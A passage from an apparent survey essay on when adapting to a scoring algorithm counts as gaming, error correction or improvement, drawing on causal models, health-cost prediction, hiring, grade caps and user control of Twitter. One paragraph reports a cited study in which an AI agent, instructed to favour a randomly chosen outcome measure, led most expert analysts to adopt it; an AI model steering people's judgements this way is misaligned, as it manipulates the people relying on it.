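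One might now expect a simple test, on which a rule invites gaming whenever it uses a feature that doesn't affect the target. Miller and colleagues show that this test fails. In their example, *X* affects *Y*, and *Y* affects *Z*, with some random noise at each step:

- *X* = noise
- *Y* = *X* + noise
- *Z* = *Y* + noise

For the hiring case, let *X* be practice, *Y* skill and *Z* contributions, so that contributions only reveal skill. The company scores applicants on contributions alone, with the rule *f*(*z*) = *z*. An applicant chooses how much to change her practice, *a*, and her contributions, *b*. She gains *b* from the higher score and pays

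½(*C*₁₁*a*² + 2*C*₁₂*ab* + *C*₂₂*b*²)

The middle term determines whether practice and contributions are easier or harder to raise together. Suppose the cost matrix has rows (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.25). The negative entries mean that practice and contributions each make the other easier, as when someone who practices writes contributions faster. Her net gain is then *b* − ½(*a*² − *ab* + 1.25*b*²). It is highest where *a* = 0.5*b* and 1.25*b* − 0.5*a* = 1, which gives *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1.

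So she increases her practice by 0.5 and her contributions by 1. Because skill rises one for one with practice, *I*(*f*) = 0.5, and the rule incentivises improvement even though it depends only on a feature that has no effect on skill. She practises more because changing both gives her a net gain of 0.5, whereas changing only her contributions would give her at most 0.4, by raising them by 0.8.

Her score has still risen twice as much as her skill. The extra skill would have raised her contributions by 0.5 without further effort, so the other 0.5 is padding. Under the formula, this counts as improvement, but someone who thinks gaming means inflating an estimate could fairly say she both improved and gamed.

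If the off-diagonal entries change from −0.5 to +0.5, practice and contributions each make the other harder, perhaps because both have to fit into the same free evenings. The same calculation then gives *a* = −0.5 and *b* = 1. The applicant cuts her practice to make room for contributions, her skill falls, and *I*(*f*) = −0.5. The rule and the arrows are unchanged, but the rule now incentivises gaming. A company that wanted the first result could keep its rule and offer free training that made contributing easier.

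All of this assumes that the target is skill. Suppose the target is instead free time, which falls by one unit for each unit of practice. For the first applicant, who practises more, the formula now gives −0.5. Her practice therefore counts as gaming instead of improvement, even though her costs, the rule she faces and her behaviour are all the same.

| Practising and contributing together is | Applicant's response | *I*(*f*) if the target is skill | *I*(*f*) if the target is free time |
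|---|---|---|---|
| cheaper | practice +0.5, contributions +1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| dearer | practice −0.5, contributions +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

A software company has little reason to make applicants' free time its target, though the applicants may care about it a great deal. The graph gives no reason to prefer one target over the other. Once someone has named a target, whether an adaptation raised it, and by how much, is a matter of fact, and everyone involved can be wrong about it, including the operator. But the facts do not determine which variable should be the target or whether more of it is good. Miller and colleagues take the target as given and write mainly from the decision-maker's perspective, so they can present the distinction as causal while conceding that the labels carry the operator's moral judgement.

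### A health algorithm that predicted cost

An algorithm's target can differ from its stated goal, even when the choice of target looks like a technical detail. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to find patients for "high-risk care management". This gives people with complex needs extra attention from nurses and doctors. The algorithm's stated goal was to predict health needs, but it predicted each patient's costs for the following year.

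The algorithm, which did not use race as an input, predicted cost well, and about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost on average $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they face more barriers to getting care. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated their needs. At the score where the health system automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

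Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new algorithms on the same kind of data, changing only the target. Avoidable cost means the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed in the top 3% for risk.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
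| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three perform similarly by the usual measures, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last. A hospital could not decide which row to choose by making the predictions more accurate. There were reasons to choose cost, since part of the programme's purpose was to save money and much of the industry predicted cost too. Obermeyer and colleagues think that any of the three could be justified as a measure of who would benefit. Choosing between them means deciding how much a saved dollar matters compared with an untreated illness, which is a value judgement even if the person making it picked a measure only because it was convenient to take from insurance records.

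The study did not look at patients who adapt, but suppose a woman with badly controlled diabetes learns how the algorithm works and starts seeing specialists more often, this year and next, to get into the programme. If the target is cost, her change counts as improvement, because the extra appointments raise her costs. If the target is her need for care, she has gamed the algorithm, because the appointments have not increased that need. But if her score was too low because she had trouble getting care before, she has much the same reason for gaming it as a physician who exaggerates to get a patient needed care.

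When the manufacturer heard about the results, it confirmed them by repeating the analysis on its own national data. It then worked with Obermeyer and colleagues on a target that combined health with cost, which cut the measured bias by 84%. A later study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, offers a way to compare the three targets using about a thousand patients' records. Such tests help an operator that already wants to measure need fairly, but they would be of little interest to an insurer that only wanted to predict its future bills.

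Targets are often chosen less deliberately than this suggests. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with fifteen data scientists in education and health care about how they turn ideas such as the "authenticity" of a student's writing into something a model can predict. They wanted a target that was valid, but also simple, easy to predict and usable elsewhere, and that needed few resources. When a candidate proved too hard to predict, they sometimes swapped it for another. This is a sensible way to work with limited data, but it means that whether a student has improved or gamed may depend on which outcome happened to be predictable.

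A target that looks innocent can also disadvantage a group. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), drawing on the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, gives an example in which poorer employees rarely live in the city centre and have further to travel. An employer that made punctuality its target would tend to mark them down. If one of them started leaving home an hour earlier, she would be improving if the target was punctuality, but gaming if the target was productivity and she got no more done.

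### Who sets the target when people can do both

The standard model of strategic classification treats every adaptation as gaming. Many newer models also allow subjects to improve, so they need a way to distinguish improvement from gaming.

Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2022), in *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve*, describe a school that can offer several routes to a diploma, where each student takes the easiest route open to them. Suppose a student could pass an exam by memorising answers for 20 hours, or complete a project that takes 50 hours and teaches the trade. If the school offers both, the student memorises answers and graduates unqualified. If it drops the exam, and the diploma is worth 50 hours' work, the student does the project. But dropping the exam may also shut out a student who can't manage the project but would have learned from preparing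 for the exam. Ahmadi and colleagues give an efficient method for choosing the routes that qualify the most students without passing any unqualified ones. Choosing the best routes becomes computationally hard if the school will tolerate a few unqualified graduates in exchange for more qualified ones.

The method requires knowing in advance, for each student and each route, whether the student would end up "truly qualified". In the diagrams, a blue line means yes and a red line means no. For a bank, Ahmadi and colleagues suggest that the routes could be different definitions of "credit-worthy", so the bank chooses among definitions while the colours stay fixed. Somebody must have used a further definition to colour the lines. For the bank, that definition is presumably repayment, which is what the bank wants from a loan. The school's definition is less settled, because employers, teachers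 and students may disagree about what makes someone qualified for the workforce.

In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, qualification matters because the firm gains from each qualified person it accepts and loses from each unqualified one. Improvement in this model always leaves the subject qualified, but subjects who were already qualified can also choose it, and their qualification doesn't change. They still count as improving because of the kind of action they took, such as studying for the exam. But if the target is simply being qualified, raising their scores this way is gaming in the basic sense.

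Chen, Wang and Liu (2020), in *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation*, sort features into immutable ones such as age, improvable ones such as education, and manipulable ones such as social media presence. They treat any feature whose effect is unknown as manipulable, and they place the sorting itself outside the scope of their work. This is a cautious policy for a lender, but it puts the burden of proof on the applicant. If she takes a budgeting course that nobody has studied, the lender's model treats it like padding a profile until someone shows that it helps. "Gaming" then includes actions whose usefulness is simply unknown, as well as those known to be useless. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) is more explicit about whose judgement is involved. It counts effort as desirable when it goes into features "deemed desirable by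 the principal", the economists' word for the operator.

Rather than sort features, Shrivastava and colleagues assume that a person who moves to a new set of features has the same chance of being qualified as people who had those features all along. This is reasonable for coursework, but it also implies that parents who filled the attic with books would make their child as likely to be qualified as a child from a bookish home. Shrivastava and colleagues say their assumptions suit features that are real credentials or investments in skill "rather than mere signals". An operator therefore still has to know which features are mere signals before it can trust the model.

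Whether a rule can induce improvement also depends on costs. In the model of *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026), no rule will get anyone to improve if a unit of gaming costs less than a unit of improvement and the evaluation happens only once. Repeated evaluation helps because real gains last. The model multiplies the cost of improvement by 1 − *βγ*, where *β* and *γ* are numbers below 1 that reflect how far ahead people look and how well they retain what they gain. If improvement costs 10, gaming costs 6, and both numbers are 0.8, the effective cost of improvement falls to 3.6, which is less than the cost of gaming, so a suitable rule may work. Someone whose circumstances keep her from looking ahead faces a cost closer to the full 10. The model treats her choice to game as a response to these costs, which seems fairer than blaming it on bad character.

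### Relative to a target, but not arbitrary

Whether an adaptation counts as gaming depends on the target, and somebody picks the target, but that does not make "gaming" mean whatever that person wants. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs and not to people, so whether it is poisonous depends on who eats it, but nobody decides what it does to a dog. Likewise, an operator that names skill as its target cannot make contributions build skill by announcing that they do. Naming the target in advance also limits the operator's discretion.

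People can check whether a model predicts the target its makers named, and the result doesn't depend on what they want. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 language models to write code for predictions in child welfare, health care and employment. In child welfare, the target was a child's risk if the agency did not step in. The agency's records include children it had already helped, so a predictive model trained on all the records can mistake a child who responds well to help for one who doesn't need it. With no guidance, none of the six language models in the first round dealt with this problem, and five newer ones did so in 23% of their answers. When the prompt stated the target, the assumption behind it and the procedure for estimating it, the language models got it right 99 to 100% of the time.

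The choice of target was much less secure. Zhang and Coston cite a study by Anthropic in which expert analysts worked with an AI agent instructed to favour a randomly chosen outcome measure, and 92% of the analysts chose that measure. So even experts may adopt a target for no better reason than that it was suggested to them.

A target can be ruled out because it doesn't serve the operator's own goal, as when a programme whose stated goal was to find patients with complex needs used cost as its target. It can also be ruled out on other grounds. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) separates permissible stand-ins for a target from impermissible ones, such as race or an outcome other than the intended one, which are excluded for ethical or functional reasons. It warns that an operator that checks an algorithm only against a permissible stand-in may approve an algorithm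 that predicts an impermissible one very well.

Even when the target is agreed, the data may not show whether someone has gamed the score. Courts use risk scores to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the data record arrests and that nobody can observe true offending. Suppose a man moves from a heavily policed street to a quiet one and his score gets better. He has improved if the target is avoiding arrest, but he has gamed the score if the target is avoiding crime and he behaves just as he did before. Arrest records cannot show whether his behaviour has changed. Analysts can test how far their conclusions depend on the assumed gap between arrests and offences, which is useful for judging an algorithm but gives a court little basis for accusing this man of gaming.

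These replies answer the charge that anything goes on the causal view, but they still allow more than one target. A hospital could give good reasons for predicting either avoidable cost or the number of chronic conditions. The diabetic woman's extra appointments might well raise neither, but a patient who went to the emergency room instead of waiting for an appointment would raise her avoidable cost without adding to her chronic conditions. Whether she had improved or gamed would depend on whether the hospital should care more about its emergency bills or its patients' chronic conditions, and a causal graph cannot show which should matter more.

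## The view that society's purposes decide

One answer is that society's purposes should settle the question, not the hospital's own preferences. Society lets hospitals, universities and employers sort people because it expects the sorting to serve a wider purpose, such as getting care to the sick or jobs to people who can do them. If so, that purpose should set the target, and an operator that pursues a different target is making a mistake, even if it likes the results.

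Laufer and colleagues build this idea into a model with three players instead of two. Society wants to find people with some quality, such as competence in law, but cannot test them itself, so it delegates the job to an operator. By "society" they mean anything from a regulator with written powers to public values that nobody in particular enforces. The operator is as strategic as the subject. It has its own aims and may design a test that serves those aims better than society's.

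In athletics, for example, the hosts of a track meet want world records, and a springier track helps runners set them. The track at the Tokyo Olympics in 2021 contained rubber granules for this reason. Track builders could go much further, but World Athletics, the sport's governing body, limits the materials they may use, because a springy enough track would act like a trampoline. A runner who unknowingly sets a record on an illegal track has pleased the hosts and done nothing dishonest, but the record still shouldn't stand. A two-player model would combine the hosts and World Athletics into a single operator and leave out the conflict between them.

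### Four sets of states

The model describes each subject by a *state*, which includes anything about her that an evaluation might care about, such as how good she is at multiplication and how she got that way. Four sets of states matter:

- *I*ₛ: the states that society values
- *I*ₑ: the states that the operator wants
- *P*: the states that pass the test
- *R*: the states that the subject can reach with the effort she has to spend

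A subject starts in one state and may move to another in *R*. She can pass only if some state is in both *R* and *P*. Each state is either in or out of each of the four sets, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Two-player models in effect assume that *I*ₛ and *I*ₑ are the same set, so they cannot describe an operator that tests for the wrong thing.

Laufer and colleagues' main example is a prestigious law firm that invites job applicants to play a round of golf during their interview visit. The firm wants lawyers who grew up in affluent families, and uses golf to find them. The example is a deliberate caricature with some basis in fact. Laufer and colleagues cite Rivera's research on elite firms, which found that applicants from well-off backgrounds did better at every stage of hiring. Some law schools sponsor golf lessons for students who have never played, and participants in one such programme,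 at Arizona State University, called golf "an access issue".

The table shows the eight combinations for this firm, leaving out *R*. Society values a strong record, and the firm wants people who grew up playing golf. A result is right for society if the candidate passes when society values her state and fails when it doesn't. The last column applies the same standard to what the firm wants.

| Record | Grew up playing golf | Result | What happened | Right for society? | Right for the firm? |
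|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Yes | Passes | The interview went well | Yes | Yes |
| Strong | Yes | Fails | She was ill on the day | No | No |
| Strong | No | Passes | She took golf lessons at law school | Yes | No |
| Strong | No | Fails | She had few chances to network | No | Yes |
| Weak | Yes | Passes | She networked over golf | No | Yes |
| Weak | Yes | Fails | She failed a drug test | Yes | No |
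| Weak | No | Passes | She lied about her experience | No | No |
| Weak | No | Fails | The interview went badly | Yes | Yes |

The capable student who takes golf lessons already has the abilities society values, but she would fail the firm's test without the lessons. When she passes, the firm has hired someone it didn't want, so a two-player model would count her lessons as a threat to the test and might be used to find ways to discount them. But she can do the work, and only the firm's preference for a certain upbringing stood in her way. Laufer and colleagues see her lessons as resistance to an unjust criterion and think they may be ethically acceptable.

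The causal view can't reach this conclusion just by changing the target. If the firm gave up its snobbery and made legal competence its target, but still held its interviews on the golf course, golf lessons would still raise the result without making anyone a better lawyer, which is gaming in the basic sense. Miller and colleagues' formula compares the target before and after an adaptation. Her case is different for Laufer and colleagues because she was already competent, and they ask whether the right person got the job.

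The weak candidate who lies about her experience also gets a job that the firm didn't mean to give her, but society doesn't benefit. The firm wanted someone from an affluent family, society wanted someone who could practise law, and she is neither. The firm's prejudice doesn't excuse her, because she would have been a poor choice even for an unprejudiced firm, and her clients will suffer as a result.

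The table classifies candidates by where they end up, not by whether they were honest. A strong candidate who pretended to have grown up playing golf would be in the same row as the one who took lessons. A state can include how a person reached it, so society could value competent lawyers only if they were honest in getting the job. But someone has to add that condition, and Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot settle ethical questions by itself.

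### When an unfair test excuses gaming

Laufer and colleagues hold that the moral standing of an adaptation often depends on the moral standing of the evaluation that provoked it. People usually assume that a test is sound and that anyone who beats it in an unforeseen way has done something wrong. Laufer and colleagues want the operator's aims and methods to face the same scrutiny before anyone blames the subject. A student who cheats on a maths test may still deserve disapproval, but in their view gaming may be justifiable in competitions "where the rules have not been designed in good faith".

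Whether an adaptation is legitimate probably shouldn't depend on whether the test's designers acted in good faith. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, discuss an algorithm that Amazon developed to screen résumés. Amazon trained it on data from its own past hiring, which favoured men, and the algorithm systematically disadvantaged women. Even if Amazon's engineers had sincerely hoped to make hiring more neutral, a woman who left a women's rowing club off her résumé would have had as good a reason as if they had been bigots. And although the golfing law firm acts in bad faith, the weak candidate was still wrong to lie. It seems to matter more whether the test rejects people for bad reasons, and whether the adaptation corrects for that. The designers' sincerity mainly affects how much to blame them.

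Bad faith is also hard to prove. An operator whose results repeatedly differ from its stated aims can blame the difficulty of measurement, and sometimes it will be right. Laufer and colleagues point to "holistic review" in college admissions, where a college considers the whole applicant without saying exactly how. This avoids defining aptitude for college, which people disagree about, but it also lets the college favour the friends of its trustees.

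Even a justified adaptation leaves the test unchanged. Golf lessons make one result fairer, but golf still counts as much as before. A capable student whose law school has no golf programme still fails, and if the firm has only one vacancy, the student who took lessons may get it instead of her.

### Grades that suit everyone involved

The model also covers cases where the operator and the subject both get what they want. Laufer and colleagues cite a study of 200 American colleges and universities in which A's rose from 15% of letter grades in 1960 to 43% in 2009. Students like high grades because employers look at them. Universities like them because successful graduates improve their reputation and contented ones donate. Instructors who grade generously tend to get better student evaluations, which can help them get promoted.

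It is hard to explain what is wrong with seeking out generous graders using a two-player model. If the operator's purposes decide, a student who does this hasn't gamed a university that is glad to see its students' averages rise. In the three-player model, *I*ₑ has grown and *I*ₛ has not, so the university approves of many students whom society would not want to have top grades. Society may lose because employers can no longer tell who excelled, or because students work less when an A is easier to get. Laufer and colleagues note that people strongly disagree about the ethics of grade inflation.

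Harvard is now trying to reverse the trend. *I Voted for the Cap on A's* (Rinard, 2026) reports that the share of A's in its philosophy courses rose from 30% in 2015–16 to 66% last year, and Rinard feared that grades would become meaningless. From fall 2027, most undergraduate courses will be able to give A's to at most 20% of their students plus four more, according to The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to ‘Nudge'* (2026). A lecture course with 200 students could award 44 A's, or 22%, while a seminar of ten could award six. Some performance-based courses are considering dropping letter grades, so the cap would not affect them.

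The cap makes it harder, if anything, to say what society wants from a grade. *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026), a Harvard Crimson editorial, argues that grades should show whether students have mastered a subject by demanding standards, rather than whether they have outdone their classmates. Suppose 30 students in a class of 50 master the material, and the cap allows 14 A's. If grades exist to pick out the best students, that may be about right, but if they exist to certify mastery, 16 students get a lower grade than they earned. One of those 16 might have avoided this by choosing a small seminar, where the cap is looser. That would be gaming the cap if grades are for ranking, but if they are for certifying mastery, she would only be getting the grade she had earned.

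### Gaming as an undeserved result

In their 2026 article, Cofone and Strandburg define gaming as socially undesirable strategic behaviour that wins subjects benefits they do not deserve. An adaptation that does society good is therefore not gaming, whatever the operator thinks of it. They have a separate category for adaptations that correct a mistake.

They classify adaptations by what happens to the result. A result is positive if it benefits the subject, and true if it is correct from society's point of view.

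| Adaptation | Result without it | Result with it | Example from hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | True negative | False positive | Lying about work experience |
| Error correction | False negative | True positive | Removing signs of gender that a biased algorithm would mark down |
| Improvement | True negative | True positive | Taking a course in software that the job requires |

The basic definitions have no category for error correction, so they count most of it as gaming. The applicant with a 62 who bought eight points to clear a bar of 70 was qualified, so by this classification she corrected an error the operator would have made. An unqualified applicant with a 58 who bought seven points to clear a bar of 65 was gaming. Both acted for the same reason, and neither gained any ability.

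In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), Cofone and Strandburg counted adaptation as socially undesirable gaming only when it made a proxy less informative about the *operator's* underlying goals. By 2026 they had replaced those goals with the "socially preferred basis for the decision", which may come from law, moral priorities or policy, though they present their definition as unchanged. The two definitions agree for a court that faithfully carries out public policy, but they give opposite answers for the golfing law firm. Golf lessons make golf a worse guide to a candidate's upbringing, so they count as undesirable gaming under the 2019 definition and as error correction under the 2026 one. The 2019 article doesn't apply its own definition consistently, since it approves of job applicants who change their names to get past a biased algorithm.

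Its hardest example is a prisoner who lies about her drug addiction. The policy is to grant parole to people who are unlikely to be violent, but the algorithm predicts rearrest for any offence. Because of her addiction, she may well be arrested again for a drug offence, though not for violence. If she hides it, the algorithm underestimates her chance of rearrest, and she gets the parole that the policy says she should have. Cofone and Strandburg call this socially beneficial error correction, though they allow that it is more controversial than improvement.

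The parole decision may be right, but the lie could affect other cases. If parole boards learn that prisoners often hide addictions, they will trust denials less, and prisoners who truthfully deny an addiction will be worse off. A definition based on what is socially undesirable ought to include that harm, but a classification by true and false results leaves it out. Removing signs of gender from a résumé does not seem to cause comparable harm, because the employer loses only information it should not have been using.

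### When an operator warns of gaming

Cofone and Strandburg focus mainly on operators who cite gaming as a reason to keep their rules secret. For example, New York City uses a lottery to assign children to schools, and officials say they keep the details from parents partly because parents would game the system. Cofone and Strandburg analyse such claims as a *principal–agent problem*, which can arise when one party, the agent, acts for another, the principal, but knows more about the work and has its own interests. Here the operator is the agent and the public is the principal.

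An operator pays for any improvement to its proxy, while much of the harm from its mistakes falls on other people. It also has more reason to avoid some mistakes than others. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of PredPol, a program that police departments use to predict crimes, which produced 99.4% to 99.9% false positives depending on the type of crime. They argue that the police would complain if it missed a crime, but the people it wrongly flagged had no say. An employer with more good applicants than jobs likewise has little reason to care how many good ones its first screen rejects, even if most of those are women, because it can still fill every job.

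Weak proxies are easier to game than strong ones, and often cheaper. In an example from the 2019 article, a software company screens applicants by whether they subscribe to computer magazines. The company could truthfully say that publishing this rule would lead people to subscribe to get hired. But subscriptions were never a good sign of programming skill, and the company could have used grades in software engineering courses, which are hard to raise without learning something. The warning about gaming, though accurate, gives the company an excuse to hide a bad test.

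The operator's mistakes can help show whether gaming is its real concern. If it already accepts many unqualified people and does little about it, its objection to gaming that would let in more of them is odd. If it wrongly rejects many qualified people, some of those who adapt will be correcting its errors. Suppose it has rejected 100 applicants, 60 of whom were qualified, and 20 of the 100 then learn a trick that gets them accepted. If the 20 are a representative sample, 12 of them have corrected an error and eight have gamed the rule, so the operator makes four fewer mistakes than before. If only 20 of the 100 had been qualified, four would have corrected an error and 16 would have gamed the rule, so the operator would make 12 more mistakes.

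In practice the sample may not be representative, because tricks cost money and the people who can best afford them are not always the most qualified. Cofone and Strandburg say that an operator citing gaming as a justification should explain why gaming is more likely than error correction, and should publish its error rates so that others can check.

They don't dismiss every warning about gaming. They concede that operators care about making sound decisions, and that a secret, gameable proxy is sometimes the best that society can get at a reasonable cost. There may also be a good reason to make one kind of mistake more often than another. Denying food stamps to a family that needs them does more harm than giving them to a family that doesn't, so an agency that can't afford to be very accurate should err on the side of giving them.

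A more serious difficulty is that counting mistakes requires knowing the right answer from society's point of view, and an operator that knew the right answer would not need a proxy. Cofone and Strandburg suggest examining a sample of cases more closely, or checking how past decisions turned out. This works reasonably well for loans, because lenders can see whether borrowers repay, although nobody can see whether a rejected applicant would have. It works less well for the law firm, whose reviewers would first have to agree on what makes a good lawyer.

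### Who speaks for society

Laufer and colleagues concede that society is "not a monolithic actor". They describe its interests as a bundle of values and leave others to disentangle them. The verdict on an adaptation can depend on which of those values are chosen. *Non-linear Welfare-Aware Strategic Learning* (2024) also considers the operator, the subjects and society, but it measures social welfare by how people's adaptations affect their qualifications. Golf lessons do nothing for society by that measure, because they don't make the student a better lawyer. Hiring her would count only as a gain for the subjects, whose welfare the paper measures by how little the operator underestimates them. Laufer and colleagues count hiring her as a gain for society because a capable person got the job.

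Defenders of this view could reply that people who disagree about what society wants may still agree about what it doesn't want. Few people would argue in public that law firms should choose lawyers by their parents' income, and a firm that did so would probably not publicize it. Such a firm could not defend itself well by pointing out that society has no single aim. That objection is far stronger at Harvard, where ranking students and certifying mastery are both respectable purposes for grades. Someone who says that society wants grades to rank students is taking a side in that dispute and still has to argue for it.

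Even when the purpose is clear, somebody has to apply it to particular cases. World Athletics does so under written rules, and a runner can appeal to it if local organisers wrongly disqualify her. But Laufer and colleagues point out that the governing body also wants dramatic events and publicity, so it may need supervision too. They suggest that each overseer may need another overseer, which leaves open where the chain should end. Cofone and Strandburg assume for their purposes that disclosure to the public or an oversight body leads to accountability, and say that ensuring this is a separate, complex problem. At Harvard, the faculty voted for the cap, so the people who had awarded the inflated grades also decided how to correct them.

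### What a private operator owes the public

The law firm might also reply that it isn't society's agent, because it spends its own money and never agreed to find good lawyers on the public's behalf. Cofone and Strandburg gave this reply some weight in 2019, when they wrote that private operators serve "less obviously" as agents of the public, though their decisions about jobs, housing, education and credit can affect the public interest. By 2026 they argued more firmly that private operators in those four fields are agents of the public for certain purposes, because antidiscrimination and consumer protection laws give them duties to the public. In a footnote, they call the proper scope of such duties contentious and decline to discuss it.

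But the argument depends on that scope. A law against choosing lawyers by race or sex doesn't oblige a firm to choose the best ones. If the partners hired only fellow opera lovers, they would pass over some better lawyers, but they might not break any such law, and it is hard to say what duty to the public they would have neglected. Cofone and Strandburg add that market economies rest on the assumption that pursuing private gain typically improves social welfare, but that assumption could equally be a reason to leave the partners alone.

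The golfing firm is easier to criticise than one that loves opera, because Laufer and colleagues treat golf as an indirect proxy for being white and male as well as rich. Society has a strong claim to set the target for courts and public schools, and some claim wherever the law restricts what a private operator may consider. It has very little claim over a golf club that uses the same round of golf as its entrance test, and a newcomer who takes lessons to get into the club has improved.

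### When subjects judge their own merit

Laufer and colleagues stipulate that the student who takes golf lessons has a strong record, but real applicants have to judge their own merit and have a reason to judge it generously. The weak candidate may sincerely believe that she would make an excellent lawyer and that the firm was too snobbish to notice. If believing that one was correcting an error were enough to make an adaptation legitimate, nobody who sincerely believed it could be gaming.

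Neither Laufer and colleagues nor Cofone and Strandburg says that it is enough. Under Cofone and Strandburg's definition, whether a benefit is deserved doesn't depend on what the subject thinks, so the weak candidate has gamed the test even if she is sincere. They also look for evidence in patterns of mistakes across many decisions, which don't depend on the operator's word or the subject's. But these patterns don't much help a person decide what to do. Suppose an employer's algorithm rejects 100 women, 30 of whom are qualified. Any of the 100 can reasonably suspect the algorithm of bias, but most of them would be wrong to conclude that they deserve the job.

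This is a good objection to a woman who invents a qualification because she is sure the algorithm has underrated her, since her justification depends on being right about her own merit, but it is much weaker against one who removes the signs of gender from her résumé. The second woman needs to believe only that the employer should not count her gender against her, not that she is qualified. If she is unqualified and gets the job, this is gaming under Cofone and Strandburg's classification, because a true negative has become a false positive. But an equally unqualified man with the same résumé would have got the job without changing anything, so she has only got the algorithm to treat her as it would have treated him.

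## The view that those being judged may decide for themselves

A woman who removes signs of her gender from her résumé can defend doing so without showing that the employer or society will benefit. Some writers hold more generally that people being evaluated have their own standing to adapt, whatever the operator calls the result. In the modest version of this view, their interests only have to be counted when deciding whether an adaptation is permissible. In a bolder version, they decide for themselves whether it is. Most defenders of the view argue for the modest version, though they sometimes write as if they had established the bolder one.

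### Controlling the Twitter algorithm

Burrell, Kahn and colleagues studied what people say when they notice that software is ranking them in *When Users Control the Algorithms* (2019). They collected 8,875 tweets, posted between September 2018 and January 2019, that contained the phrase "Twitter algorithm" or a close variant. They sampled the first ten of every hundred, and two researchers independently coded each tweet for themes such as complaints and explanations. They dropped tweets that had disappeared or that they couldn't interpret, which left 718. In 17% of these, users tried to control the algorithm or told others how to.

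Burrell and colleagues point out that people who tweet about an algorithm probably know and care more about it than most users do. The 17% therefore doesn't show how common such attempts are among users in general, but the tweets do show how varied they are. One user, who thought Twitter was suspending accounts for the word "kill", suggested writing "kale" instead. Critics of politicians urged each other to post screenshots of offending tweets, because retweeting a message gives it a wider audience even when the retweeter condemns it. Fans of a Korean pop singer worked together to get his name onto Twitter's list of trends, and switched to a new hashtag when the old one failed. Other users left out the names of people they were discussing, to keep those people's supporters away.

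Burrell and colleagues call all of this *control*, meaning "purposive influence toward a predetermined goal", and argue that it can be legitimate whether or not it counts as gaming. Someone who pays off a debt to raise a credit score controls the score without gaming it. Someone who mutes accounts to change what appears in their own timeline takes nothing from other users. Control also matters for people's dignity, and many use it for good purposes, such as avoiding harassment. Burrell and colleagues add that a few companies now own the places where people gather online. Because users can't easily go elsewhere, the companies have a weaker claim to set whatever terms they like.

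This gives users a claim to some control, but doesn't establish how much. Two of the tweets describe very similar tactics. One user complained that people were flagging role-players' tweets for words like "murder" to get accounts they disliked suspended. Another wanted Twitter to remove accounts that seemed to belong to paedophiles, and had been reporting them for threatening violence because that seemed the nearest category. Both campaigns used reports that didn't quite fit the facts to turn the algorithm against someone else. Anyone who approves of only one of them is making a judgement about its targets that doesn't follow from the value of user control. Burrell and colleagues acknowledge that mobs and their victims can use the same methods. They call for clearer definitions of legitimate control but don't offer one.

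### What autonomy can justify

Bambauer and Zarsky give a more general argument from autonomy. Gaming gives a person back some control over the information an algorithm uses to judge her. They also argue that a system nobody can game is bad for dignity, because people who can't bend a rule comply automatically instead of deciding whether to comply. A driver whose car cannot exceed the speed limit deserves no credit for keeping to it. Bambauer and Zarsky even see some value of this kind in a criminal's escape from detection, though they expect other interests to usually outweigh it.

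The argument supports leaving people able to game a system more than it supports gaming it. A promise is worth something partly because its maker could break it, but breaking it is usually still wrong. Operators also have autonomy, and Bambauer and Zarsky concede in a footnote that an operator's countermeasures are a problem for autonomy only if one discounts or ignores the operator's own. Doing so may be reasonable when the operator is a national credit bureau, but it is less so when the operator is a widow choosing a lodger.

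Bambauer and Zarsky also describe gaming as a form of protest against sorting people at all. Suppose a lender charges careful borrowers $100 and risky ones $200, and there are equal numbers of each. If everyone learns to look careful, the lender can't tell them apart and has to charge everyone about $150. Its customers have then forced it to pool them "without the legislature or courts having to get involved". They think whether this is desirable depends on whether society is better off with careful borrowers subsidizing risky ones. The careful borrowers might have voted for the subsidy, but they weren't consulted. If some of them stop borrowing at the higher price, the lender will have to charge the rest even more.

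Brunton and Nissenbaum's book *Obfuscation* (2015) defends a narrower tactic, adding misleading or ambiguous data so that the true data is hard to use. TrackMeNot, a browser extension that Nissenbaum helped to develop, sends search engines a stream of random queries so that the user's real searches are hard to pick out. Brunton and Nissenbaum see obfuscation as a tool of the weak, for people who can't refuse to hand over their data or find out what happens to it. The defence depends on this imbalance of power, so it is much weaker for a large company that floods a review site with praise for itself.

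Obfuscation also differs from most gaming because the person often wants no score at all, or a useless one. One Twitter user in Burrell and colleagues' sample was pleased to find that Twitter's list of the user's supposed interests was "all over the place". An inaccurate list gives the user some privacy without taking a place or prize that somebody else wanted. Obfuscation can still do harm if enough people do it because, as Bambauer and Zarsky note, false data spoil a shared resource. If thousands of people fake their location to protect themselves, for example, a traffic map stops being much use to anyone.

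### A right to game an insurer

In *The right to game AI-systems*, Van den Boom (2026) proposes that people should have a "right to game" systems that make important decisions about them. Van den Boom calls this right a speculative artefact. It is imaginary and not meant to be legally enforceable, and its purpose is to make people think about who holds power over these systems.

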